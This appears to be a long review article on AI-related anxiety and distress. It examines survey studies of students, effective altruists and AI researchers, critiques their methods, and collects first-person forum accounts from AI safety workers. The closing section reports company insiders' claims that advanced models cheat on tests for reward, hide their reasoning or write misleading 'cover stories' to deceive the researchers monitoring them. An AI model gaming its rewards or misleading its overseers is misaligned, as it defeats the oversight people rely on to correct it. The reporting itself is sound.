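In the German survey, people with higher AI anxiety had more symptoms of depression (a correlation of 0.32) and of general anxiety (0.34). They were also slightly less satisfied with their lives and had a weaker sense of purpose. Climate anxiety is linked to general anxiety about as strongly as AI anxiety is.

AI anxiety and depression had a modest correlation of 0.32, which means they share about a tenth of their variance. Knowing how anxious someone is about AI would improve a guess about how depressed they are, but most guesses would still be poor. Depression and general anxiety were much more strongly correlated in the same survey, at 0.81.

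Chinese students show almost the same link. *Social Media Fatigue and Depressive Symptoms Among Chinese University Students* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,108 first- and second-year students at one university in Fujian between May and October 2025, and found a correlation of 0.33 between AI anxiety and depressive symptoms. It measured depression with two questions, about low mood and loss of interest over the previous two weeks, which give a combined score from 0 to 6. Its model predicts that a student with fairly high AI anxiety (one standard deviation above average) will score about 0.6 points higher than an otherwise similar student with fairly low AI anxiety. That difference is noticeable between groups but too small to be a basis for diagnosing an individual.

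The link was stronger among students who saw themselves as better off than others, though the effect was small. Wu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that these students have more to lose if AI disrupts the careers they were counting on. That explanation is reasonable, but they did not ask students about losing status.

Their study also gives a reason to be careful about what the AI scale measures. AI anxiety correlated twice as strongly with social media fatigue (0.66) as with depression, and there is no obvious reason why that fatigue should go with a fear of humanlike robots. Some students may find everything digital stressful, and others may tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. In the German version, at least, agreeing with any of the 21 statements raises the anxiety score, so a person who agrees out of habit will appear anxious.

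### Which comes first

Because these correlations are cross-sectional, they can't show whether fear of AI leads to low mood, low mood leads to fear of AI, or both. Low mood could plausibly lead to fear of AI because depression makes people tired and pessimistic, and a student in that state may conclude that she will never keep up with AI.

Jin, Wu and Jin (2026), in *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students*, tried to work out the direction of the link between depression and AI anxiety by looking at individual symptoms. In November 2025 they collected 2,090 online questionnaires from Chinese students and kept 1,610 after removing those with signs of careless answering. They treated each of the nine depression questions and 21 AI statements as a point in a network, and connected two points if the answers were related after allowing for all the others.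 The most important connections between the two questionnaires involved fatigue on the depression side and fear of falling behind in AI on the other.

To give the lines a direction, Jin and colleagues had a computer search for the set of arrows that best fitted the data, and repeated the search on 10,000 random resamplings of the students. The connection between fatigue and fear of falling behind was stable, with a strength of 0.90, meaning that it appeared in about 90% of the resamplings. But its direction was uncertain. The arrow pointed from fatigue to fear with a probability of only 0.55, which is barely better than chance but above the 51% threshold they had set for accepting a direction. The method also excludes loops, so it could not have shown that fear and fatigue worsen each other, even if they do.

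Jin and colleagues suggest that depression may make people more vulnerable to AI anxiety, but they warn that the result does not establish which came first. Their warning deserves more weight than their suggestion, though the suggestion is still useful because it challenges the usual assumption that AI must be the cause.

Wu and colleagues used a more common technique, mediation analysis. They assumed that social media fatigue leads to AI anxiety, which leads to depression, and calculated that AI anxiety accounted for about 58% of the link between the other two. They say this is a statistical pattern, not proof of a cause. If the order is reversed, so that depression leads to AI anxiety, which leads to social media fatigue, their published correlations imply that AI anxiety accounts for even more of the link, about 73%. Both figures come from the same students answering the same questions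 on the same day.

Research on student motivation has the same problem. *The relationship between AI anxiety and academic motivation among university students* (2026) acknowledges that the relationships could run in reverse. A student who has lost interest in their degree for other reasons may find AI more threatening, or may blame AI for the loss of interest.

### Do 96% of people fear death because of AI?

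The most alarming figures in this literature come from a 2023 survey of 300 people in Saudi Arabia, but they are wrong, and the paper's own tables show why. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported that 96% of respondents had a fear of death related to advances in AI, 93% feared condemnation and 92.7% were anxious about meaninglessness. They warned of a "potential psychological pandemic".

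Alkhalifah and colleagues recruited people through social media between July and December 2023, and about three quarters of them were 30 or younger. They used an existing questionnaire about general existential anxiety, which has 13 yes-or-no statements such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." Their only change was to add "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement.

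Someone whose father is dying may well say yes to that statement, with or without the prefix. The researchers had no second group answer the same statements without the prefix, so they could not tell what effect it had. But they also asked whether people knew about recent AI such as ChatGPT, and 143 of the 300 said no. Of those, 138 (97%) still counted as fearing death, compared with 92% of the people who had tried ChatGPT. It is hard to see how AI could be causing this fear in people who had not heard of it.

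The scoring made the problem worse because a single anxious answer was enough to count someone as anxious about a concern. Each concern except fate has two statements, one expressing anxiety and one denying it, so a person can show anxiety by agreeing with the first or disagreeing with the second. The paper does not say how many anxious answers were required, but the number can be worked out from the totals. For death, 271 people agreed with the first statement, 185 disagreed with the second, and 288 counted as afraid. If both answers had been required, the total could not have been higher than 185, so one must have been enough. The same is true of every other concern.

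Under that rule, 75% of people who answered two statements by tossing a coin would count as anxious, because their chance of giving no anxious answer is a half times a half, or 25%. Fate has three statements, and if all three counted, coin tosses would produce a rate of 87.5%, close to the 86.3% found among real respondents.

The item table also implies that 168 people, or 56%, gave both anxious answers about death (271 + 185 − 288 = 168).

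| Concern | At least one anxious answer (the published figure) | Both answers anxious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 96% | 56% |
| Condemnation | 93% | 71% |
| Meaninglessness | 93% | 70% |
| Guilt | 88% | 60% |
| Emptiness | 79% | 30% |
| Coin-tossing, for comparison | 75% | 25% |

Under the stricter rule, death drops from first place to fourth, and the figure for emptiness is close to what chance would produce. The remaining figures are still high, but the problem with the prefix affects them just as much, so they are not a corrected estimate of how many people AI has frightened.

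Many of the answers also contradict each other. Of the 115 people who agreed that they are not anxious about death because they are prepared for whatever it may bring, 103 had also agreed that they often think about death and that it makes them anxious. A few may have had mixed feelings, but most were probably confused, in a hurry, or inclined to say yes. The survey was in English, which probably made it harder for participants in Saudi Arabia to understand.

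The totals in Alkhalifah and colleagues' paper are also inconsistent. The anxious answers in the item table give an average of 9.60 out of 13, but the subgroup averages combine to 8.77. Over 300 people, the difference is 250 answers, which is exactly how many people gave the anxious answer to the second statement, about being resigned to fate. The figures agree if the total score omitted that statement, apparently by mistake, since the paper describes a score from 0 to 13. This mistake does not change the broad picture, but other errors are harder to correct. For example, one table lists 211 people as single and another lists the same people as married.

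Even taken at face value, the study is poor evidence that young people are in crisis. People under 20 had the lowest average score of any age group, at 7.60, and people in their fifties had the highest, at 10.38, though that group had only 24 people.

One result does link existential anxiety to AI. People who strongly disagreed that AI might replace them at work averaged 5.85 on the anxiety measure, compared with about 9.4 for those who agreed. Fear of losing one's job could lead to larger fears about meaning and death. Alternatively, anxious people, or people who tend to agree with any statement, may have agreed with both the statement about AI and the anxiety items.

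Alkhalifah and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a history of mental illness, so that existing disorders would not distort the results. This was understandable, but it removed the people whom frightening news about AI may distress most. It also makes the headline finding less believable, because it means that all but 12 of 300 people with no diagnosis feared death because of AI.

### Following people over time

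Every study of AI anxiety described so far measured people once. A search of PubMed, the main database of medical research, found no studies published since the start of 2025 that tracked AI anxiety in the same people over time. A similar search found no meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. These were single searches of one database, so they could easily have missed relevant studies.

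The most relevant study is about dependence on AI rather than fear of it. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (2026) uses surveys of students at three points in time to examine whether relying on AI leads to anxiety later. Jin and colleagues cite another longitudinal study, of adolescents, in which depression predicted later dependence on AI but dependence did not predict later depression. Someone can depend on a chatbot without being afraid of AI, so these studies don't show whether such fear causes distress. The adolescent study does show that low mood can come before a troubled relationship with AI.

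Researchers could quickly get better evidence by surveying the same people again. The most recent group covered here, the imaging students in Sichuan, answered in March and April 2026, before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the November forecast. A second survey could show whether students whose AI anxiety had risen since the spring were also sleeping worse or thinking of giving up their studies.

An experiment would provide stronger evidence still. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either a forecast that AI will soon outperform human researchers or an equally long article about something else, and measure everyone's mood before the reading, straight afterwards and a week later. Because the assignment is random, a difference in mood between the groups after the reading would show that the forecast caused it, and the last measurement would show whether it lasted. None of the studies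 above did this. However, reading one article in a laboratory is much less exposure than months of reading the news at night, and the researchers would have to look after anyone it upset.

Studies of distress about advanced AI would need different questions from those on the AI Anxiety Scale. The scale includes an item about feeling anxious when reading the manual for an AI product, and someone who has just read that AI may kill everyone within ten years has no new reason to feel that kind of anxiety.

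## Surveys of people who work on AI risk

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg's team asked people who work on extinction risk, factory farming and other large problems how their work affects them psychologically. Greenberg presented the results in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast that he recorded with Luisa Rodriguez in mid-June.

Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people stopped partway through. Rodriguez gives the number as about 80 in her summary of the episode. Respondents also included people who build the effective altruism movement.

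### Six problems each, but few disorders

Respondents chose their difficulties from a list. The right-hand column below shows what each rate's margin of error would be if 80 people picked at random had answered every item.

| Difficulty | Share who chose it | Range due to chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% | 58–78% |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 49–71% |
| Burnout | 59% | 48–70% |
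| Guilt | 56% | 45–67% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 43–65% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 22–42% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 19–39% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% | 18–38% |
| Fear of death (one's own or other people's) | 22% | 13–31% |

The median respondent chose six difficulties. Among respondents, 52% said that such problems hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

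The order of the top five means little. In a group of 80, the counts for impostor syndrome (the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job) and burnout differ by about one person, and those for impostor syndrome and anxiety by about five. The drop from 54% for anxiety to 32% for loneliness is too large to attribute to chance. None of the five most common difficulties necessarily has anything to do with AI, and a junior lawyer could easily have all of them. Fear of death, the difficulty most closely related to extinction, has the lowest rate that Greenberg gave.

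The median of six depends on how many difficulties were on the list, because a longer list gives respondents more to choose from. The nine rates in the table add up to 408%, so the average respondent chose about four of those nine, and the full list was probably longer.

A list also reminds people of troubles they would not have brought up themselves. When respondents described their difficulties in their own words, about 13% mentioned isolation or trouble with relationships, and about 9% mentioned death. Open questions miss some troubles, though, because people write down only what is uppermost in their minds. The share seriously troubled by fear of death may well lie between 9% and 22%.

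Greenberg reported that "very few" respondents appeared to have a clinical disorder. This is compatible with 29% reporting hopelessness or depression, because his team combined the two in one item, since they often occur together, and a policy researcher can feel hopeless about regulation without meeting the criteria for a disorder. But Greenberg gave no percentage, and "very few" could mean one person in 80 or six in 80, a difference that would matter for any comparison with other professions.

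Some of the people worst affected may not have answered the surveys. According to a Korean news report, 이's *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in September that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had taken leave because of mental strain. Several cases at one institute don't establish how common this is, but they show that the strain can be bad enough to stop someone working.

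### Who took part

Clearer Thinking recruited participants through an open post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It described the survey as being about "psychological challenges" and what helps people deal with them. That wording probably attracted people who were struggling, so the survey's rates are likely to be higher than in the field as a whole. The short version took about five minutes, which may have persuaded some exhausted people to answer.

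The post also invited people who no longer did this kind of work. This makes the 45% harder to interpret, since some of those who had "considered" leaving may have left.

One question asked how difficult the work had been for respondents' mental health, with answers that ran from zero upwards. Respondents could not report that the work had improved their mental health, which made the work look worse. A couple of people complained about this. One of them said hopelessness had been among their biggest problems before they started, and the work had largely resolved it.

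Others said that their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, because doing something small was easier to bear than dreading it passively. People who start this work usually see more frightening material than before, so these accounts are some evidence against the idea that constant exposure to it harms people in the field. But the accounts rely on memory, and people whose anxiety rose after starting were more likely to leave and stop reading the forum, so their experiences may be missing.

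The team also asked which remedies had helped most. Therapy, medication, and talking to friends and family were each named by the largest shares of the people who had tried them. Asked what advice they would give a newcomer, many respondents recommended working at a sustainable pace, having friends outside the field, and acting on early signs of trouble, such as waking up stressed, before burnout sets in. These answers show what people believe helped them, and some would have recovered anyway.

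Greenberg gave no separate results for AI safety, the largest omission for readers interested in AI, and searches found none elsewhere. The rates for AI safety workers could be lower than the overall ones, since these researchers mostly think about a disaster that may never come, while people who study factory farming watch animals suffer now. The rates could also be higher, because a researcher who expects that disaster within two years may feel an urgency that campaigners against factory farming do not. Separate results might not have settled much, because with 40 people in each group, a difference of less than about 22 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

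The figures also predate the break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed over the summer, Jacob Coxon's resignation in September and the November forecast. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health courses for effective altruists, ran its own survey on mental health and productivity in February 2026 and promised to publish the results, but a brief search found none. That survey predates those events too.

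### Lonely in Australia and New Zealand

An earlier survey, from 2024, did focus on AI safety. An organiser in Australia and New Zealand wanted to know what was stopping people there from building careers in the field. The organiser interviewed 35 of them for about an hour each, grouped the obstacles they described into 15 categories, and then ran a survey asking people to rate each one from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Of the 37 respondents who gave their career stage, 17 already worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to.

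Respondents rated a lack of well-paid local jobs as the greatest obstacle (3.11), followed by a lack of mentors (3.03) and confusion about how much more they needed to learn (2.72). People in governance and policy gave the highest rating to the lack of jobs (3.46), and people in technical research to the lack of mentors (3.30). The first group had 13 people and the second had 21, so these differences are only suggestive.

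The interviews had also brought up two kinds of distress often enough for the organiser to add a question about each. One was about loneliness:

| How often respondents had felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career | People |
| --- | --- |
| Always | 2 |
| Often | 12 |
| Sometimes | 12 |
| Rarely | 7 |
| Never | 3 |

Of the 36 people who answered, 26 (72%) had felt lonely at least sometimes, including 14 (39%) who had felt lonely often or always. The 72% is more than twice the 32% in Greenberg's survey, but people who are only sometimes lonely may not have ticked loneliness on Greenberg's list. The 39% is probably the fairer comparison, and with groups this small it is not clearly different from 32%.

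The other question was about negative emotions, and 83% had felt them at least sometimes. Its examples were low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure, which are common among people looking for a job. The survey was designed to find obstacles to a career and had no question about fear of what AI might do. It is good evidence that a scarcity of jobs, mentors and colleagues troubles people, but it can't show whether the prospect of extinction troubles them more.

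Distance from the centres of the field was still a problem two years later. In November 2026, makataomu (2026) warned about neglected mental health in *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, written for people early in their careers who were trying to enter AI safety from regions with few networks. Makataomu admitted putting off writing it for about six months because timelines seemed short.

### The danger or the job?

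People in the field disagree about why so many of them are struggling. Some blame the moral weight of the work. A person who believes their work might help prevent human extinction always has a reason to do more, and one of Greenberg's respondents wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". On this view, people can burn out even without working especially long hours, because they never feel entitled to stop. Therapists who treat them describe a similar state of constant alertness.

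Others find this explanation a little too flattering. People may prefer to attribute their exhaustion to worry about humanity's future rather than to insecure work, such as a three-month contract. The sceptics point out that AI safety resembles early-career academia in its long hours, weak boundaries between work and life, competition for status, and shortage of permanent posts.

The argument about job insecurity is strong. Many people enter AI safety through fellowships, which are short research or training placements that last 9 to 12 weeks or three to five months. Programme organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research places in 2026. A 2025 estimate put the number of full-time posts at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety at about 1,100, which is probably a considerable undercount. Because of that, and because many fellows stay only a few months, the two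 figures don't give a reliable ratio of fellows to jobs. But the field plainly trains far more people than it has openings for in any one year.

Those people face selection repeatedly. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. It accepted about 15% of applicants in 2024 and more recently between 4% and 7%. About three quarters of its fellows go on to an extension of 6 to 12 months, but in 2024 they had to win an outside grant first. When MATS followed up 18 people five months after their extensions, six were doing independent research, four were studying for doctorates, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, more than a fifth had also done another fellowship.

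MATS also says that about 80% of its alumni remain in AI safety. This figure doesn't measure job stability, since it includes people who go from a fellowship to an extension to a grant.

A sceptic tested the comparison with academia by comparing Greenberg's rates with published figures for doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates). A chatbot compiled the academic figures, so exact percentages are best checked against the original studies. In most of the comparisons, the two figures also measure different things.

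| | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work–life boundaries | 68% have trouble switching off | 78% of doctoral students rank work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian doctoral students have frequent impostor thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% report anxiety or worry | 17% of doctoral students have clinically significant symptoms |
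| Depression | 29% report hopelessness or depression | 24% of doctoral students have clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin were severely or very severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Leaving | 45% have considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs have considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

The two anxiety figures are the least comparable pair in the table. Greenberg's 54% covers any anxiety or worry about work, while the 17% comes from a meta-analysis of nine studies with 15,626 doctoral students and counts only those with clinically significant symptoms. Greenberg's "very few" is a closer match for the 17%. If he meant less than 17%, his respondents may have been in better clinical health than the average doctoral student, despite everything else they reported. No one can say so with confidence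 unless he publishes the number.

The last row is the best evidence for the sceptics. The 51% and 45% figures are close, although "cutting back" is a smaller step than leaving and the academics had to give mental health as their reason. Postdocs seem at least as likely to think about leaving, and nearly all of them work on subjects that nobody expects to determine the world's future.

Defenders of the moral explanation reply that the comparison supports them, because academia has low pay, too many doctorates and little job security, whereas AI safety is well funded. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy without those pressures, they argue, something else must be the cause. This assumes that AI safety is free of those pressures, but some well-paid fellowships last only twelve weeks, while a postdoc's contract usually lasts for years. The strength of the argument therefore depends on what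 share of the field has stable work, and nobody has published a count.

Two older surveys of effective altruists give the moral explanation little support. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* reports that most respondents to the movement's 2022 survey said involvement had a neutral or positive effect on their mental health. It also reports that an analyst found no significant difference between people focused on the long-term future, many of whom worry about extinction, and people focused on present problems such as poverty. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* reports that in a 2019 survey of 303 people, those more involved in the movement had slightly better mental health, though the link was not statistically significant.

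These results would be stronger evidence if they were newer. In 2022 hardly anyone expected AI to outperform human researchers within five years, and the article suggests that growing concern about existential risk may have changed the picture. The results also concern people's interest in a cause, which is different from working on it full time. People who care about poverty also carry a moral burden, so the comparison tests only whether extinction is worse to think about than children dying of malaria, and it may not be.

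In the two weeks before they answered the 2019 survey, the 303 respondents lost 1,758 hours of work to mental illness and worked 16,737. They lost an average of almost six hours each, nearly a tenth of the hours they might otherwise have worked.

Burnout is also common among people whose work is unrelated to preventing extinction. Segal and Rachitsky (2026), in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, summed up their 2025 survey of the technology industry as "burned out, but optimistic". A year later, they described a workforce split in half, with one half feeling more capable because of AI and the other unsure whether they still had a place. AI safety researchers use the same tools and could belong to either half. Some may fear that AI will take over their research before it threatens anyone's life.

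On the present evidence, insecure work explains impostor feelings, burnout and thoughts of leaving fairly well, but it explains guilt less well. A postdoc may feel guilty about a late paper, but Greenberg's respondents described guilt about resting at all while the need was unlimited, which seems to come from the moral stakes. The two causes probably also make each other worse. Suppose Hanne, near the end of a fellowship, believes the next two years will decide how AI turns out. If she were rejected for her next position, she would lose her income and, as she sees it, her only chance to help, whereas a historian of medieval trade would lose the income but could try again in three years.

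### Telling the two apart

The next survey could help show whether job insecurity or the stakes of the work cause more distress by asking how long respondents' contracts have left to run, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and when they expect AGI. If insecurity is the main cause, people on short contracts should be more distressed than permanent staff who hold the same beliefs. If the stakes are the main cause, people who expect catastrophe soon should be more distressed than colleagues with equally secure jobs who don't. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups would require nearly 200 people in each, which would be hard but not impossible to recruit in such a small field.

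Even then, gloomy people might both expect catastrophe and find it harder to win permanent posts. Fellowship programmes could partly avoid this problem. Applicants who narrowly got in probably differ very little from those who narrowly missed out, so a programme could ask both groups about their mood before the decision and six months after it. A lasting gap in mood would show the effect of winning or losing a place, since rejection would have little or no effect on how dangerous applicants think AI is.

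Measuring people's mood before and after major news could test the other explanation. Permanent staff had the same contracts before and after the November forecast, so if someone had been measuring their mood every month, a sharp fall in November would have been hard to blame on their employers. A simpler place to start would be to compare rates of mental health problems among effective altruists with those in similar groups, which the Centre for Effective Altruism knew of nobody having done. The obvious comparison group is other AI researchers, who have similar degrees and employers but mostly different worries.

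### What other AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. In June and July 2024, the team at University College London emailed 99,516 researchers found through papers they had posted online since 2020. About three quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

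This group was very different from leaders in the field of existential risk. The organisers of a meeting for such leaders surveyed them in February 2026, and the 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

The contrast is real but smaller than the 3% suggests. Researchers could name only their greatest worry, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten might reasonably write "unemployment" because it is more likely. The team also put related answers into separate categories. Another 4.0% wrote about aligning or controlling AI, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% about safety in general and 1.0% about humans losing their power to act. Together with existential risk, these come to about 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category.

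The response rate was also low. O'Donovan and colleagues reported 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were 4.3% of those they emailed. People with strong feelings about AI, for or against, may have been the most willing to reply.

Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes the survey as asking researchers "what keeps them up at night". The survey had no questions about sleep or other signs of distress, so its results can't show whether AI researchers at large are less distressed than those in AI safety.

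The survey results may help explain the loneliness, though. More researchers named the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%) or exaggerated claims about it (5.1%) as their greatest worry than named existential risk. A doctoral student in AI safety at an ordinary computer science department in 2024 probably had more colleagues who worried about hype than about extinction. Some of those colleagues would have regarded the student's research as part of the hype.

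That student might find more sympathy today. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The London team asked a different question, so the two results don't show how much opinion has changed. If colleagues have become more worried, people in AI safety may feel less alienated. They may also feel more afraid, because it is harder to dismiss the danger as exaggerated when their colleagues no longer do.

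## First-person accounts by researchers and young people

People who write about their own distress often explain how it developed, including how a forecast about software can lead somebody to agonise over buying a cup of cocoa. They describe what they came to believe and what they felt next, so readers can judge whether each step makes sense. A percentage from a survey doesn't explain this, though surveys can measure how many AI safety workers feel guilty. First-person accounts can't show how common a feeling is, because people choose whether to write them and most don't.

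Much of the early testimony appeared on LessWrong, an online forum whose members were arguing about the dangers of AI long before ChatGPT.

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to work on AI risk, wrote on the forum that humanity would not solve the alignment problem and that he expected everyone to die. Some readers hoped the post was an April Fools' joke, but according to a comment he endorsed, only the title and one answer near the end were jokes.

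He was worried about motivation. If the chance of survival is almost zero, doubling it leaves it at almost zero, and people find it hard to keep working for that. He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity", which he measured in bits:

dignity gained = log₂(odds of survival afterwards / odds of survival before)

The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Raising the chance from 33% to 50% doubles the odds from 0.5 to 1, which earns one bit. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% also roughly doubles the odds and earns one bit. A researcher who thinks the situation is desperate can therefore score as well as an optimist.

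Yudkowsky also wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought humanity's chances of survival were around 50%, and had burned himself out to some degree. He didn't regret that, but he was now taking some time off and being kinder to himself. He felt less pressure to keep working because he had lost most of his hope that the work would make the difference.

Some readers found the post much more distressing. One said it had made them cry and guessed, without data, that such thoughts badly hurt 10–40% of AI researchers.

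Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, thought Yudkowsky's strategy was right but disliked his slogan about dying with dignity. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) wrote that the phrase made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player works out which cards could still save the game (the "outs") and plays so as to be ready for them. Thinking about how good the future could be helped him get up in the morning. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had hurt their motivation.

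Critics replied that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows what might save humanity. They warned that someone who wrongly decides that one desperate plan is the only out may do something reckless and ruin chances they never noticed. One critic expected the post to do most readers good but worried that a few of them could cause great harm. Another suspected that people liked Ladish's slogan because it was less depressing, whether or not it improved their work. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was bad for him, but much less sure that his own phrase would suit everyone.

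Nobody measured which slogan worked better, but the exchange shows that two people can plan for the same terrible odds and feel quite differently about them. A person's estimate of the danger therefore doesn't determine how distressed they will be.

### Does the fear feed itself?

In November 2022, a LessWrong member called Valentine argued that forum members' fear was mostly not about AI. He had experienced the same fear, and at his worst, in 2015 and 2016, he became severely depressed and came close to suicide. He also remembered it as thrilling. Everything had felt "epic", and even the way a workshop dealt with its rubbish seemed to affect whether humanity would survive.

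He compared the process to addiction. A person has a painful feeling that may have nothing to do with AI, and thinking hard about the end of the world distracts from it. The pain is still there afterwards, so they do it again until it becomes a habit. The thoughts keep the body in a state of alarm, which supplies energy for more thinking. Then they talk to other people, who become alarmed too, and the whole community grows more frightened.

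Valentine did not deny that AI was dangerous, but he argued that you are not seeing your situation accurately if your body is preparing to fight or flee when your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes. By that standard, Hanne is making a mistake when she lies awake at three in the morning, heart pounding, reading AI news. She faces no immediate threat, and she can't do anything about a forecast that night. He advised people to stop analysing, notice the fear in the body and let it pass a little at a time.

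Some readers recognised themselves. One had used thinking about AI strategy as an escape, and made real progress on the problem only after learning to stop. Another had friends who announced the end of the world whenever a new model came out, and who seemed to compete over who was most worried, as if worry were a sign of intelligence. A third knew two people with a similar fear about the environment. He thought they had ordinary anxiety but weren't seeing a doctor because they had a respectable explanation for it.

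Others said the description didn't fit them at all. One just wanted to "keep the people I love from dying". Another attacked the test with a thought experiment in which you are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days unless you find the five-digit code for the door. Trying all 100,000 codes at one per second takes about 28 hours. You are in mortal danger even though no single minute matters much. A defender of Valentine answered that panic would only make you worse at trying codes. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than Valentine's, which is that a frightened person has misjudged the danger.

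Valentine also made his theory hard to disprove. He wrote that needing an answer to the question about "the real AI problem" was itself a product of the addiction, so anyone who objected could look like another addict. One critic pointed out that the same argument would work against a baseball fan who insisted on caring about the Red Sox. A more sympathetic reader, who had found Valentine's advice about the body useful, rejected the choice between being sober and being drunk. People do good work while still learning to handle their fears, and probably always have.

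The idea that communities amplify fear is still plausible, because people pick up moods from their friends. But anxious people may also be more likely to join a forum about the end of the world, which would make its members anxious even if they had no effect on one another. To separate the two effects, someone would have to measure people's anxiety before and after they joined, and none of the commenters had such data.

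A later post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggested a simpler check, in which readers who were afraid of AI would pause in 2028 and reconsider. Its author's parents remembered warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. Such false alarms are weak evidence about AI, but fixing a date is sensible because people who write down today what they expect to have happened by 2028 will find it harder to move the deadline without noticing.

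### Cocoa, crying and lunch

One reader replied to Valentine with an older account of guilt, written by someone who had spent 12 years talking to "small hundreds" of people as they came to take superhuman AI seriously. Some used to buy themselves hot cocoa because they had nothing more important to do with the money. Now that the money might help save the world, they wondered whether to agonise over each cup, and whether buying one meant they didn't care. Others went to the beach because avoiding burnout was on their to-do list. Rest is difficult to enjoy once it has to be justified by the work it makes possible. The writer thought that coming to take superhuman AI seriously was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion.

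*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting everyone you value to be destroyed within a decade or two. In April 2022, its author had written a short guide that told readers to be gentle with themselves and not to act rashly. The author later decided that this advice was good but incomplete.

A 24-year-old who now works in AI safety wrote to reassure others who felt that way. At 21, they had read another of Yudkowsky's essays and then spent nearly a year burned out, crying at night as they imagined superintelligent machines taking away everyone they loved. They still take the risk seriously but are much calmer. It helped them to think that everyone who lived before us has died, and that those lives still had meaning. It also helped to think that if AI replaces humanity, it will have learned from what people wrote and did, so kindness today might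 still matter.

This writer's fear faded even though the danger didn't seem to go away. It's impossible to tell whether the philosophy, the job or the passing of three years eased the fear. The writer describes themselves as unusually prone to fear and existential dread, which probably made the bad year worse than it would have been for most readers of the same essay.

A much-discussed forum post on mental health in AI safety appeared in August 2026. Its author admitted to biting their nails from anxiety, said it was stressful to try to prevent a disaster that the world seemed determined to bring about, and told others who felt the same that they were not alone.

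Within days, someone who had spent the summer at a residential programme in the San Francisco Bay Area described living among colleagues. Residents often worked, lived and had lunch with AI safety people, then met them again at evening events. One had arrived well connected and ready to change their life for the field, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. The author didn't think the workload alone explained the burnout. This person already had trouble separating work from life, and there was hardly anywhere to go where people weren't talking about AI.

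Living like this can make a person seem strange to family and friends. Residents casually discussed whether humanity would survive the century, and one reminded the others how insane this sounded to everyone else. The author pointed out that a parent can believe the danger is real and still think their child is crazy to drop out of university for it. An old friend can respect the work but find the researcher too intense to talk to. In both cases, the people close to the researcher accept the argument, and the alienation comes from how the researcher has acted on it.

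A commenter who had returned to an ordinary job in Philadelphia wrote that it was "crazymaking" even to think about AI safety outside the Bay Area, because nobody around them understood. This complicates Valentine's argument. A community of frightened people may well make its members more frightened, but leaving it can isolate people who still hold the same beliefs.

Another commenter, from a different safety-critical industry, recalled being helped by regular meetings where people who handled the same technical problems at different organisations compared what they were seeing. The meetings were not meant as emotional support, but the commenter no longer felt like the only person dealing with the problem.

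### Fear inside the companies

Some people who work closely with the most advanced AI are frightened by their own test results. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely.

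The sources explained how they had reached that view. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers used to catch this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story". One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

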